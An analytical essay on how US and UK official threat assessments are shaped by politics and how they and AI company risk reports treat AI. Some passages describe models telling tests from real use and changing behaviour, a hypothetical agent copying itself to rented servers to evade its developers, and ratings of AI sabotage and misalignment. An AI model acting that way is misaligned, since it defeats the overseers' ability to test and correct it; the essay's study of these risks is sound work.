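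In March 2025 Trump invoked an eighteenth-century law to deport alleged members of the gang Tren de Aragua, on the grounds that Venezuela's government was directing it. The National Intelligence Council, which also drafts the ATA, judged in a memo that the government probably was not directing the gang. FBI analysts partly disagreed, because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. Emails made public in May show that an aide to Gabbard had asked the council to rewrite the memo so that nobody could use it against her or the President. The council kept its main judgment, and Gabbard dismissed its two top leaders that month.

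She then moved the council from the CIA to her own headquarters. A spokesperson said the purpose was "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community." Betts considers the charges of political bias against the agencies much weaker than the evidence of abuse by the administration. The emails are unusually direct evidence of pressure because an official wrote down the political reason for a change. The timing of the dismissals suggests punishment but doesn't prove it. Whatever the reason for them, the council's remaining analysts saw leaders dismissed after upholding an unwelcome judgment, and they may soften a future assessment without being asked.

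### Climate change, the border and AI disinformation

The coverage of climate change shows how a subject can gain or lose prominence without a dispute over the facts. The agencies discussed it in the assessments published during Trump's first term. In January 2021 President Biden put climate at the center of foreign and security policy and ordered an intelligence estimate on it, and that April's ATA gave it its own heading. In March 2025 the agencies left it out of the assessment. Senator Angus King asked Gabbard whether climate change had been solved. She replied that the assessment focused on the most direct threats to Americans and that she didn't recall instructing anyone to omit climate change.

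Biden and Trump were both entitled to set such priorities. But Gabbard's reason is not entirely convincing, because the agencies did not apply it to every subject. The 2026 edition again has no heading for climate, yet it covers quantum computing and competition in the Arctic, and Gabbard's written testimony forecast missile numbers for 2035. If a threat nine years away is direct enough to include, climate change can't have been left out for being too far in the future.

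The 2026 edition covers threats to the homeland first, an order it openly takes from the President's National Security Strategy. That choice is also a matter of priorities. The passages that credit the President with results are more questionable. In the foreword, ODNI attributes the success of border enforcement to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border." This is a causal claim, and analysts should support it with evidence as they would any other.

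The evidence is fairly good for the border but weaker for drugs. Gabbard reported in written testimony (ODNI, 2026) that encounters with migrants in January 2026 were down almost 84 percent from a year earlier. She also credited Trump's leadership with a 30 percent fall in fentanyl deaths in the year to September 2025, but that year began about four months before he took office, and deaths had been falling since 2023. However, the agencies also wrote that the underlying causes of migration remain largely unchanged, which suggests they were not writing only to please the President.

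Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the agencies gave AI a larger place than before but made no meaningful mention of its use for disinformation or election interference, either in the assessment or at the hearing. Several officials had raised the subject at the 2024 hearing, and in 2025 the agencies had at least noted Russian deepfakes. By 2026 the administration had closed a State Department office that worked on foreign disinformation, and Republicans had pressed social media companies to moderate less. The omission came eight months before the American midterm elections, while European officials were still warning about the problem.

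ODNI's general explanation for the selection is that not every problem in the world threatens the United States directly or equally. That principle is reasonable, but it hardly justifies omitting interference in American elections. The omission matches the administration's policy so closely that political influence, or anticipation of it, seems likely. The agencies may still have concluded in secret that AI disinformation had less effect than they feared in 2024, but in that case they could have told the public.

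Some critics also wanted the 2026 edition to express more alarm. Montgomery and Yang argue in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) that the agencies underestimate America's adversaries and hedge on Taiwan. But they consider the assessment strategically sounder than the analysis in the President's strategy documents. If they are right, the agencies borrowed the strategy's order of topics but not all of its analysis.

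### Complaints from the other side

Republicans have long suspected the agencies of working against them. In 2007 the agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. President George W. Bush thought the wording exaggerated Iran's restraint just as his diplomats were trying to build pressure on Tehran. Warner quotes Bush's suspicion that the agencies had underestimated Iran because they were anxious not to repeat their mistake on Iraq, and his hope that analysts "weren't trying to influence policy."

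The judgment itself has held up fairly well. In 2015 international inspectors also concluded that Iran's coordinated work on a weapon had ended by 2003, though some activities continued later. Bush had a better case about emphasis, because the agencies led with the halt and explained only in a footnote that it did not include Iran's declared work on uranium enrichment. Many readers took the estimate to mean that Iran had stopped enriching uranium too.

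Under President Obama, about 50 analysts at Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, complained that superiors had changed their assessments of the Islamic State. Rovner's *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* describes the alleged changes as improper and meant to give an impression of progress. War on the Rocks noted that the pressure seemed to come from the command's own intelligence chiefs rather than from policymakers. A House Republican task force later found that the command's intelligence had been too positive, but the Pentagon's inspector general did not substantiate the charge of deliberate distortion.

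Each party has accused the other of distorting assessments of domestic extremism. The agencies called domestic violent extremists an elevated threat in the 2021 ATA. Republicans then argued that the Biden administration was inflating the danger, and in 2022 Representative Jim Jordan said that FBI whistleblowers had described pressure to classify more cases as domestic violent extremism, which the FBI denied. In 2020, Brian Murphy, a former head of intelligence at the Department of Homeland Security, had made the opposite complaint. He alleged that his superiors wanted the department's Homeland Threat Assessment to play down white supremacists and say more about left-wing groups. The department denied it, and the edition it published a month later called white supremacists the most persistent and lethal extremist threat at home. The allegation may have been false, or the publicity may have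 kept the department from changing the text.

The agencies have an ombudsperson to investigate such complaints. Zulauf, who has worked in that office, writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the agencies are not immune to outside influence or to internal disputes over policy. In January 2021, Zulauf reported to Congress that political appointees had altered or delayed some of the analysis on Russian interference in the 2020 election. Zulauf also found that some analysts who worked on China had hesitated to call its actions interference because they disliked the administration's policies and did not want to support them.

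People can make accusations of politicization for political gain, as Warner points out, so the number of accusations is a poor measure of how often politicization occurs. A president who dislikes a finding has a strong incentive to call it biased, and the opposition has one to describe the president's criticism as pressure on the analysts.

### How a reader can look for influence

Outsiders can rarely interview analysts, but they can compare texts.

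A change in a judgment between editions is suspicious if it follows a change in policy and no new evidence explains it. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) applied this test to Iraq and concluded that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The test works best where the evidence is public. For example, the last edition under Biden covered climate change and the first under Trump's second administration did not. The climate had not changed in between, so new evidence can't explain the omission. The test is harder to apply to Iran's weapons program, because only the agencies know what new reports arrived between editions.

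A reader can check for political omissions by listing the subjects of the last few editions, marking those that are gone and checking whether the stated reason would also exclude something that remains. Some gaps have an ordinary explanation. In March 2026 Gabbard counted at least three Islamist attacks in the United States in 2025 but did not mention that year's killings of the Democratic legislator Melissa Hortman and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The ATA is mainly about foreign threats, and another department covers domestic extremism, so this gap alone is weak evidence of political influence. A missing heading also doesn't prove that a subject was dropped. The 2026 table of contents has no entry for disease, but Gabbard mentioned it in her testimony.

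If several allied governments describe a threat and one stops, domestic politics may be the reason. But allies also face different dangers and have politics of their own, which could explain the difference. Their agreement can mislead too. On Iraq, several intelligence services seemed to confirm one another but were relying on shared reports.

Declassified versions are the strongest evidence, because they show what officials knew when they wrote for the public. Only the release of the classified estimate on Iraq let people outside government see that the public paper had left out the words "little specific information." Such documents usually arrive too late to affect the decision, and the government chooses which ones to release. In July 2025, for example, Gabbard declassified a House committee's critique of the agencies' finding that Russia had tried to help Trump in 2016. Betts notes that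 CIA professionals had objected to the release because they feared it would expose sources.

Even a clear difference between two texts doesn't show why someone made the change. In June 2025 the DIA judged with low confidence, in a preliminary report, that American strikes had damaged Iran's nuclear program less than the President claimed. In her March 2026 testimony, Gabbard used the President's own word when she wrote that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program. She may have adopted it to please him, or later intelligence may have shown more damage. She then wrote that Iran had made no effort since the strikes to rebuild its enrichment capability, which was awkward for a government that had just gone to war with Iran partly over its nuclear ambitions.

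Comparing assessments is least useful for detecting political influence that has been subtle and has lasted a long time. If analysts have softened a judgment in every edition, a comparison will show no discrepancy. The Sihanoukville error lasted about five years, and a historian had to conduct interviews to establish that policy preferences had contributed to it.

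## How have official assessments handled AI so far?

Both governments put AI on their lists before it had caused a national emergency, which is better than the American agencies did with the 2008 financial crisis. But officials have mostly described AI as making other threats worse, and have rarely given it a probability. In 2026, AI systems' ability to break into computer networks also improved too quickly for an annual document to stay current.

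### How cyberattacks reached the top of the list

Cyberattacks are the best precedent for how a new technology enters the ATA. George Tenet mentioned them in 2001, and Dennis Blair opened with them in 2010. Terrorism came first again in 2011 and 2012, according to NDTV's *Cyber attacks replace terrorism as leading threat against US*. In March 2013, twelve years after Tenet's mention, Director Clapper put cyber back at the top and told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it was "hard to overemphasize its significance."

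Clapper's explanation was that the world was sometimes adopting digital technology faster than officials could understand its security effects. Terrorism had also become less prominent. Arms Control Association's *Worldwide Threat Assessment (2013)* (2013) noted that the agencies thought the terrorist threat was still declining, particularly from al-Qaeda's core. A threat can therefore rise on the list partly because another has fallen.

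Business Insurance's *Spy agencies say cyber attacks leading threat against US* reported that the agencies saw only a "remote chance" of a major cyber attack on critical infrastructure within two years. On the scale ODNI set out in 2015, "remote" means 1 to 5 percent. No such attack on the United States is publicly known from those two years. The destructive attacks of 2014 hit a casino company and a film studio.

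That forecast was useful because it had an event, a deadline and a probability word. It also indicated that the top-ranked threat was unlikely to cause a disaster soon, which readers could not tell from the ranking. The agencies have since given AI more space without publishing a comparable judgment about it.

### AI in the American assessments, 2016–2026

The earliest substantial passage on AI in the ATA appears to be from February 2016, when the agencies widened the heading "cyber" to "cyber and technology." The Hill's *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI* quotes Clapper's list of likely consequences. He expected AI to make systems more vulnerable to cyberattack, make attackers harder to identify, and help other countries build better weapons and intelligence systems. He also mentioned accidents and unemployment.

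Some of these dangers did not require an enemy. In the full text, which the Senate Intelligence Committee printed, Clapper pointed out that false data and "unanticipated algorithm behaviors" had already caused large swings in the stock market. He was describing automated systems that did something their owners had not intended, which is similar to loss of control but less severe.

Clapper also forecast that general AI, which aims to replicate many aspects of human cognition, was "perhaps still decades away." He distinguished it from narrow AI, which performs specialized tasks such as speech recognition. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than seven years later. People disagree about whether today's models count as general AI, but they fit Clapper's own definition fairly well. Because he said "perhaps," his forecast wasn't plainly wrong, but an official who relied on it would have planned for much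 slower progress. Machine learning researchers also expected a long wait. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them the same year as Clapper's forecast, the typical respondent gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within about 45 years.

In January 2019 the agencies judged that global competition was "likely to accelerate the development of highly capable, application-specific AI systems," as quoted in NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019). Development did accelerate, and systems built for one purpose did improve. But as with the pandemic, officials anticipated the category of threat but not the form it would take. The systems that later changed the threat most were general-purpose language models, which can write an email, a computer program or a plan for an attack. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early model of this type, two weeks after the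 hearing.

In 2024 the agencies' reasons for concern about AI resembled those Clapper gave about digital technology in 2013. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, quotes their view that AI and biotechnology were spreading so fast that companies and governments were struggling to shape norms for their use. Defense One adds that the agencies described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and discussed how it might help develop new chemical weapons. The agencies also judged that governments were likely to use generative AI for repression beyond their borders over the next several years. In 2025 they paid more attention to Russia's use of AI against drones and to China's plan to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

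The 2026 edition has a chapter on technological challenges, with one part on AI and another on quantum computing. The AI part is about a page long, roughly as much as the agencies wrote on the Arctic. Much of it concerns competition, including the advantages of leading in AI, the supply of advanced chips, and China's aim to overtake the United States by 2030 (ODNI, 2026). Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, also reads the edition as presenting AI mainly as a contest between states.

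Two sentences are about control of AI itself. The agencies wrote that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. After listing military and intelligence uses, they added that these uses require "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before they are widely deployed.

Both sentences are recommendations and don't forecast what could go wrong, how likely it is, or when it might happen. Elsewhere, the agencies estimated the number of missiles that would threaten the country in 2035, so they were willing to be specific about a distant danger when they had a method for estimating it.

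Director Gabbard was more direct when she presented the assessment to senators. In her prepared remarks, which ODNI published, she said it would be critical for humans to remain in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people." She was describing loss of control as a threat in its own right. She did not say how likely it was either, and a claim about what machines "may threaten to" do would be hard to refute. People who read only the written assessment would not know she had expressed the concern this way.

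The two texts also differ on cyberattacks. The agencies wrote roughly a page on cyber threats without mentioning AI, and said elsewhere only that it could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations. Gabbard told the senators that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain," where "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Her example was an extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One attributed the campaign to China, but Gabbard named no country in her text. Her description matches a criminal case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed that month, in which someone used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations.

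### Does AI only magnify existing threats?

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) argues that the agencies are "basically right" to see AI as magnifying threats that already exist. He points out that the 2026 assessment contains nothing about human extinction or superintelligence. He also cites the Department of Homeland Security's most recent threat assessment, which covers AI's role in disinformation, cybercrime, extremism, chemical and biological weapons, and attacks on AI systems' safeguards. Almost all of these problems are older than AI. People already produced propaganda, for example, and AI lets them produce it faster and in larger amounts.

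There are good reasons to assess AI as part of existing threats. In the extortion campaign that Gabbard described, the criminal used AI to commit an old crime faster. If AI makes an existing danger worse, the officials who already deal with that danger are probably the right people to respond, and a separate AI entry could count the same harm twice. As of March 2026, no publicly known loss of control over AI had caused harm on a national scale, and the ATA mainly covers the coming year.

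But Klippenstein infers too much from what the agencies left out. He presents three sentences as everything they said about the dangers of AI. The assessment also covers AI's use in choosing military targets, designing weapons and operating uncrewed vehicles. He does not discuss Gabbard's remark about machines acting autonomously. The Homeland Security assessment he cites dates from autumn 2024, which makes it weak evidence about what officials believed two years later.

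The ATA's scope is another reason for caution. The agencies report mainly on foreign threats, but American companies build the most capable models. If a company in California lost control of a model, the danger would begin in the United States, as the 2008 financial crisis did. We would therefore expect the public assessment to omit this risk whether or not the agencies were worried about it.

More fundamentally, an assessment that considers only how AI magnifies listed risks will miss any risk that isn't listed. Suppose officials give a type of cyberattack a 4 percent chance over two years, and AI triples it. The chance rises to 12 percent, and the attack's score in the British register goes from 3 to 4. The same method cannot produce a figure for loss of control, which has no human attacker behind it, because there is no earlier entry to multiply.

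Klippenstein relies on RAND research to argue that AI is unlikely to cause extinction. He reports that RAND's researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering as possible routes and found major physical and practical constraints on all three. Those constraints bear on extinction, but a loss of control could do far less damage than that. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to rented servers and keep breaking into companies for weeks while its developers tried to find and stop it. That would be a serious emergency, but most people would survive it, as they would nearly everything else on the official lists.

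The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI systems will act against their operators' wishes and be capable enough to resist correction. The magnifier view is almost complete if they won't, but if they might, it leaves out the part of the problem with which governments have the least experience. Officials can list the risk without settling that question, since the British government lists several dangers that it gives less than a 1 percent chance.

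### What "chronic" means in Britain

The British government first listed AI in the 2023 National Risk Register, as a chronic risk. The short entry described the technology's possible benefits, general concerns about it, and government policy, including plans for an international summit on AI safety. The 2025 register again listed AI as a chronic risk, and that year the government published its first detailed study of chronic risks.

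The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 long-term problems in seven groups. It places the effects of AI in the technology group, alongside changes in cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few technology companies. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote that the analysis "is not about predicting the future." They used a different method from the one for acute risks because they considered probabilities less useful for systemic, long-lasting problems. For each risk, they described the present situation, explored possible futures in workshops, and mapped how it might interact with other risks.

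The label has practical effects, which the table sets out using that analysis and the UK government's guide to the 2026 register.

| | Acute risk | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Type of danger | A distinct event that needs an emergency response | Lasting pressure over many years |
| Likelihood | Scored from 1 to 5 over two or five years | Not scored |
| Impact | Scored from 1 to 5 | Described in words |
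| Scenario | One reasonable worst case | Several possible futures |
| Updates | Whenever officials think one is needed | A new analysis before the end of this Parliament |

Parliament can sit until 2029, so four years could pass between the two analyses of AI. The government calls the current one a snapshot and says it does not intend to update it regularly.

AI still influences the register indirectly. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk has to provide evidence of how chronic risks affect that risk. For cyberattacks, the guide explains that AI can automate attacks, make them faster and more efficient, and reduce the skill an attacker needs. The 2026 edition also adds two risks to data infrastructure, one from a cyberattack and one from other kinds of disruption. The evidence requirement is sensible, but it treats AI as a magnifier of other risks, so AI can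 change the score of a listed emergency but has no obvious way to be listed as an emergency itself.

Officials do not always have to choose between treating a problem as acute or chronic, because they can assess parts of it separately. Climate change is a chronic risk, but heatwaves and floods have their own acute entries. Reliance on digital platforms is also listed as chronic, with a new acute entry for "digital resilience failure". Officials could likewise leave AI's gradual effects on work and public debate in the chronic analysis and write an acute scenario for an AI system that people cannot stop.

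In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would do roughly that. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that AI was already a chronic risk and that the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios, but he did not say whether the next edition would include them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Five months later, the guide to the new edition still gave AI as an example of a chronic risk, and its list of the country's most significant risks did not include loss of control.

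The British government has considered loss of control and written scenarios for it, which is more than the published ATA shows. Keeping the scenarios in a department with technical experts helps because general emergency planners may not know what a plausible scenario looks like. But Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for them, so a hospital or power company can't compare them with a flood or a blackout. The department that holds them is also responsible for promoting the AI industry. Before Covid-19, the health department's low estimate for new infectious diseases stayed in place for years partly because few people outside the department examined it closely. A risk scored only inside one department could escape scrutiny in the same way.

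### Official forecasts that can be scored

British officials have made several AI forecasts with clear deadlines. Before the AI safety summit in late 2023, the Government Office for Science published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the agency that defends the country against cyberattacks, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

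| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science: generative AI is "more likely to amplify existing risks" than to create new ones | 2025 | Right |
| Government Office for Science: risks to politics and society will become as significant as digital risks | 2025 | Probably too high |
| NCSC, 2024: AI will "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" | January 2026 | Serious attacks increased, but AI's share is unknown |
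| NCSC, 2024: more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations are "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | End of 2024 | Right, on public evidence |
| NCSC, 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks are "unlikely" before 2027 | End of 2026 | Not yet settled |
| NCSC, 2025: skilled attackers will need to "remain in the loop" | End of 2026 | Contradicted by tests |

The Government Office for Science forecast the general pattern well. It expected digital risks such as fraud, impersonation and cyberattacks to be the most likely and most harmful through 2025. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues. The office also expected less skilled people to carry out attacks they previously couldn't, and the August 2025 extortion campaign supports that forecast.

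Officials were probably too pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. Many countries held elections in 2024, and researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no clear evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the results they studied. The forecast wasn't definitely wrong, though, because slower damage to public trust is harder to measure. The officials' warning that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge was wise, but hardly any outcome could have contradicted it.

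The NCSC forecast that AI would "almost certainly" lead to more attacks, which implies a probability of at least 95 percent. The number of serious attacks did rise, with the agency handling 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But it's difficult to tell whether AI caused the rise, because the figures don't show how many incidents involved it. In some of the best-known British cases of 2025, criminals got in by deceiving staff on the telephone, which doesn't require AI. The forecast would have been easier to check if the agency had said what share of attacks would involve AI, or named a type of attack that AI would make common.

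The forecast about advanced uses was clearer. During 2024, companies reported that state hackers were using language models for research, translation and programming help, which are fairly basic uses. But the forecast covered only eleven months, and a prediction that little will change in that time is usually right.

In 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated cyberattacks were unlikely. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people intervening at a few important decisions. The attacks were therefore close to fully automated, but still involved people.

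On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Two OpenAI models broke through its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had no planted way in. Conditions favored the models because the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

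The institute's test was not an attack on a real victim, so the forecast about attacks could still come true. On the British scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance, so even an attack before January would not show that the estimate was unreasonable. But the statement that skilled people would need to stay involved concerns what AI can do, not what criminals choose to do, and the test shows that their involvement is no longer necessary, at least against an undefended network of this kind. A company that planned its defenses assuming every advanced attack would need a skilled human operator would have relied on a limit that disappeared within nineteen months.

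Six forecasts are far too few to estimate an accuracy rate, and all of them come from British officials who were willing to give dates. The American assessments contain even less that can be scored. Gabbard's statement that AI will "likely" accelerate cyber threats includes a probability, but no deadline or way to measure the acceleration.

### A year in which the list fell behind

ODNI's 2026 assessment used information up to 14 March and was out of date on AI soon after publication. The table shows what happened to AI and cyberattacks during the rest of the year.

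| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | The agencies stop adding information to the ATA |
| 18 March | Gabbard presents it to the Senate |
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first model to beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network |
| By 22 June | Five allied governments' agencies warn of AI cyberattacks within months |
| July | The UK government publishes the new National Risk Register |
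| 1 December | The institute reports that newer models have beaten its hardest network |

The June warning came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) reported it on 22 June, 100 days after the American cutoff. By then the United States had placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model. The American agencies had left AI-assisted hacking out of their cyber chapter, and within about three months five governments issued a joint warning about it.

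An annual report can't avoid some delay. Under American law the next one is due on 1 February 2027, and by then readers will have gone almost eleven months without an update. That gap matters little for the size of Russia's navy, which changes slowly, but a great deal for AI, which breached both the institute's smallest network and its hardest one in that time.

But delay does not explain the whole gap. Anthropic had disclosed the extortion case almost seven months before the cutoff, and the largely automated Chinese campaign about four months before it. Gabbard used the extortion case in her testimony four days after the cutoff, so the agencies evidently knew about it. They could have mentioned AI in the cyber section in March, even though nobody outside the companies could have described the April result. Part of the gap therefore came from how the agencies divided their subjects. They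 gave AI its own section, which was mostly about competition with China, and organized the cyber section by attacker, as they had in earlier years.

British officials had less excuse for an out-of-date register, because they can revise it whenever they like. They published the new edition about three months after the April test, which an institute in the same government ran. But the guide's sentence about AI and cyberattacks is so general that it could have appeared in 2024. Planners could not tell from it that a model had recently broken into a test network, or whether the assessors had raised the likelihood of any attack as a result. An increase may not show in the scores, because the scoring bands are wide.

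When an annual assessment is slow to reflect a threat, governments can issue warnings as events develop, as American officials did before Russia invaded Ukraine. The June warning was similar. Such warnings probably give companies better notice of a fast-moving threat than any annual document could. But annual assessments influence the following year's budgets and committee hearings, and in 2026 those started from a text that treated AI mainly as a matter of economic and military rivalry.

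### Did anyone else do better?

Like officials, most other forecasters expected too little from AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did worst. AI experts were closer but still predicted slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

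Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They had solved 94 percent by September. Todd had an interest in showing that optimists were right, but he reported his own mistake, and others can check the numbers.

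Forecasters in an older tournament also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that level in July 2025. The two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. A single question is weak evidence, but Todd's larger set contains the same kind of error.

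Superforecasters usually do well by starting from base rates and assuming that the world will change slowly, which is a good rule for wars and elections. For AI, it has been better to start by assuming that the recent trend will continue. In March 2025, two months before the NCSC published its second paper, the research group METR estimated that the best model had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. It found that the length of tasks models could complete at that success rate had been doubling about every seven months, with some evidence that the doubling time had been nearer to four months since 2024.

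| If the length doubles every | Doublings from March 2025 to December 2026 | Length of task at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 | 8 hours |
| 4 months | 5.25 | 38 hours |

Both figures suggested that models would soon work alone for much longer, which was a reason to doubt that attackers would still need skilled people at every stage through 2026. The NCSC could not have used either figure to predict exactly when a model would break into a company's network unaided. Trends also end, so a forecast that extends one indefinitely will eventually be badly wrong.

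Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison could have improved their forecasts by moving their estimates of AI progress further than felt natural. Officials have a harder task because they must forecast harm as well as capability, and the two don't always rise together. The Government Office for Science probably expected too much political harm from AI by 2025, while the NCSC underestimated how soon models could attack a network without help. Raising every AI estimate by the same amount would have corrected the second error but made the first one worse.

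## Do today's AI risk assessments repeat these faults?

AI risk assessments share the main fault of the official threat lists, which is that later events could hardly contradict most of their conclusions. But AI companies revise their assessments faster than governments do, and Anthropic has let outside reviewers publish their disagreements with it.

The closest equivalent of an official threat assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, asked for. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), summarizes the evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and safeguards, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Companies also assess themselves. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* in February 2026 and a second edition in August. OpenAI rates its new models' capabilities in a few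 dangerous fields, including cyberattacks, against thresholds it set in advance.

| Question | International AI Safety Report | Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could events refute it? | Rarely, because it mostly describes existing evidence | Rarely, because the ratings are words such as "low" | Tests could refute a rating, but it gives no likelihood of harm |
| What prompts an update? | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Every three to six months | New models |
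| Who controls the text? | Independent experts | The company | The company |
| More than one scenario? | Several paths for AI progress to 2030 | Several pathways to each danger | Separate thresholds for each field |
| Earlier editions scored? | No published score | Outsiders have reviewed them but not scored them | No published score |

### Ratings that few events could contradict

In February 2026 Anthropic rated four risks. It called the risk from automated research "very low," and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons low but very uncertain. It rated the risks from known kinds of these weapons and from sabotage "very low but not negligible." The company used "sabotage" to mean a model tampering with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Its summary gave no number or time frame for any of the four risks.

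The definition of sabotage makes that rating especially hard to check. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 2 percent, sabotage that raised it to 3 percent would meet that threshold, and nobody could observe the difference.

In August Anthropic renamed the category "misalignment" (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) and raised the rating from "very low" to "low." SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. But Anthropic thought the evidence could also plausibly support "very low." If the same evidence fits both ratings, readers can't tell what either rating rules out.

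The second edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), is easier to criticize because the company divided its argument into numbered claims. For example, the company judged it "very unlikely" that it had missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It supported this with four narrower claims, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on evidence such as experience with earlier models and the company's own tests.

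Four arguments are much stronger than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly clearing a misaligned model. If they fail independently, the chance that all four do so is only 0.8 percent, but if one mistake could make them all fail, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test might make several of them fail. American analysts had this problem in 2002, when a single false assumption affected their judgments on several kinds of Iraqi weapons.

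The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests.

The International AI Safety Report has fewer claims of this kind, because its experts mostly describe what researchers already know. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports their finding that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly, which is useful to know but isn't a forecast that can be scored.

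OpenAI's ratings are easier to test. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can qualify as "Critical" for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute said in December 2026 that its own tests supported the rating. But the rating covers only capability and does not measure how likely an attack is.

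OpenAI sometimes applies a rating without claiming that a model has reached the threshold. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That was a sensible way to choose safeguards, but nobody can score the rating as a right or wrong prediction.

### What prompts a revision

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, published two shorter updates to it in autumn 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly document. Anthropic planned from the start to publish a new edition of its own risk assessment every three to six months. Both schedules are better than the ATA's annual one, although what models can do can still change suddenly between editions.

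Companies can also commit to act when a model crosses a threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic expects self-improving AI to become a concern when AI doubles the pace of progress from what it was before AI helped. In August it said that this had not happened, but that it was less confident in that judgment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the research group METR, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

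A threshold is a weak trigger if experts with access to internal data can't agree on whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous edition. The new thresholds may be better, but readers comparing the February and August ratings now have to work out how much of any difference comes from the new definitions.

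Assessing models only at their public release would also miss the period when a company uses them internally. In August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than anything the company sold. METR (2026) has argued for regular assessments of a whole company instead of checks at each release.

### Who can change or withhold findings

The International AI Safety Report has the strongest protection against political influence. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report's Office of the Chair notes that the British government commissioned it and that the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. A government couldn't rewrite the findings of such a report, but it could still influence it by choosing the chair or ending the funding.

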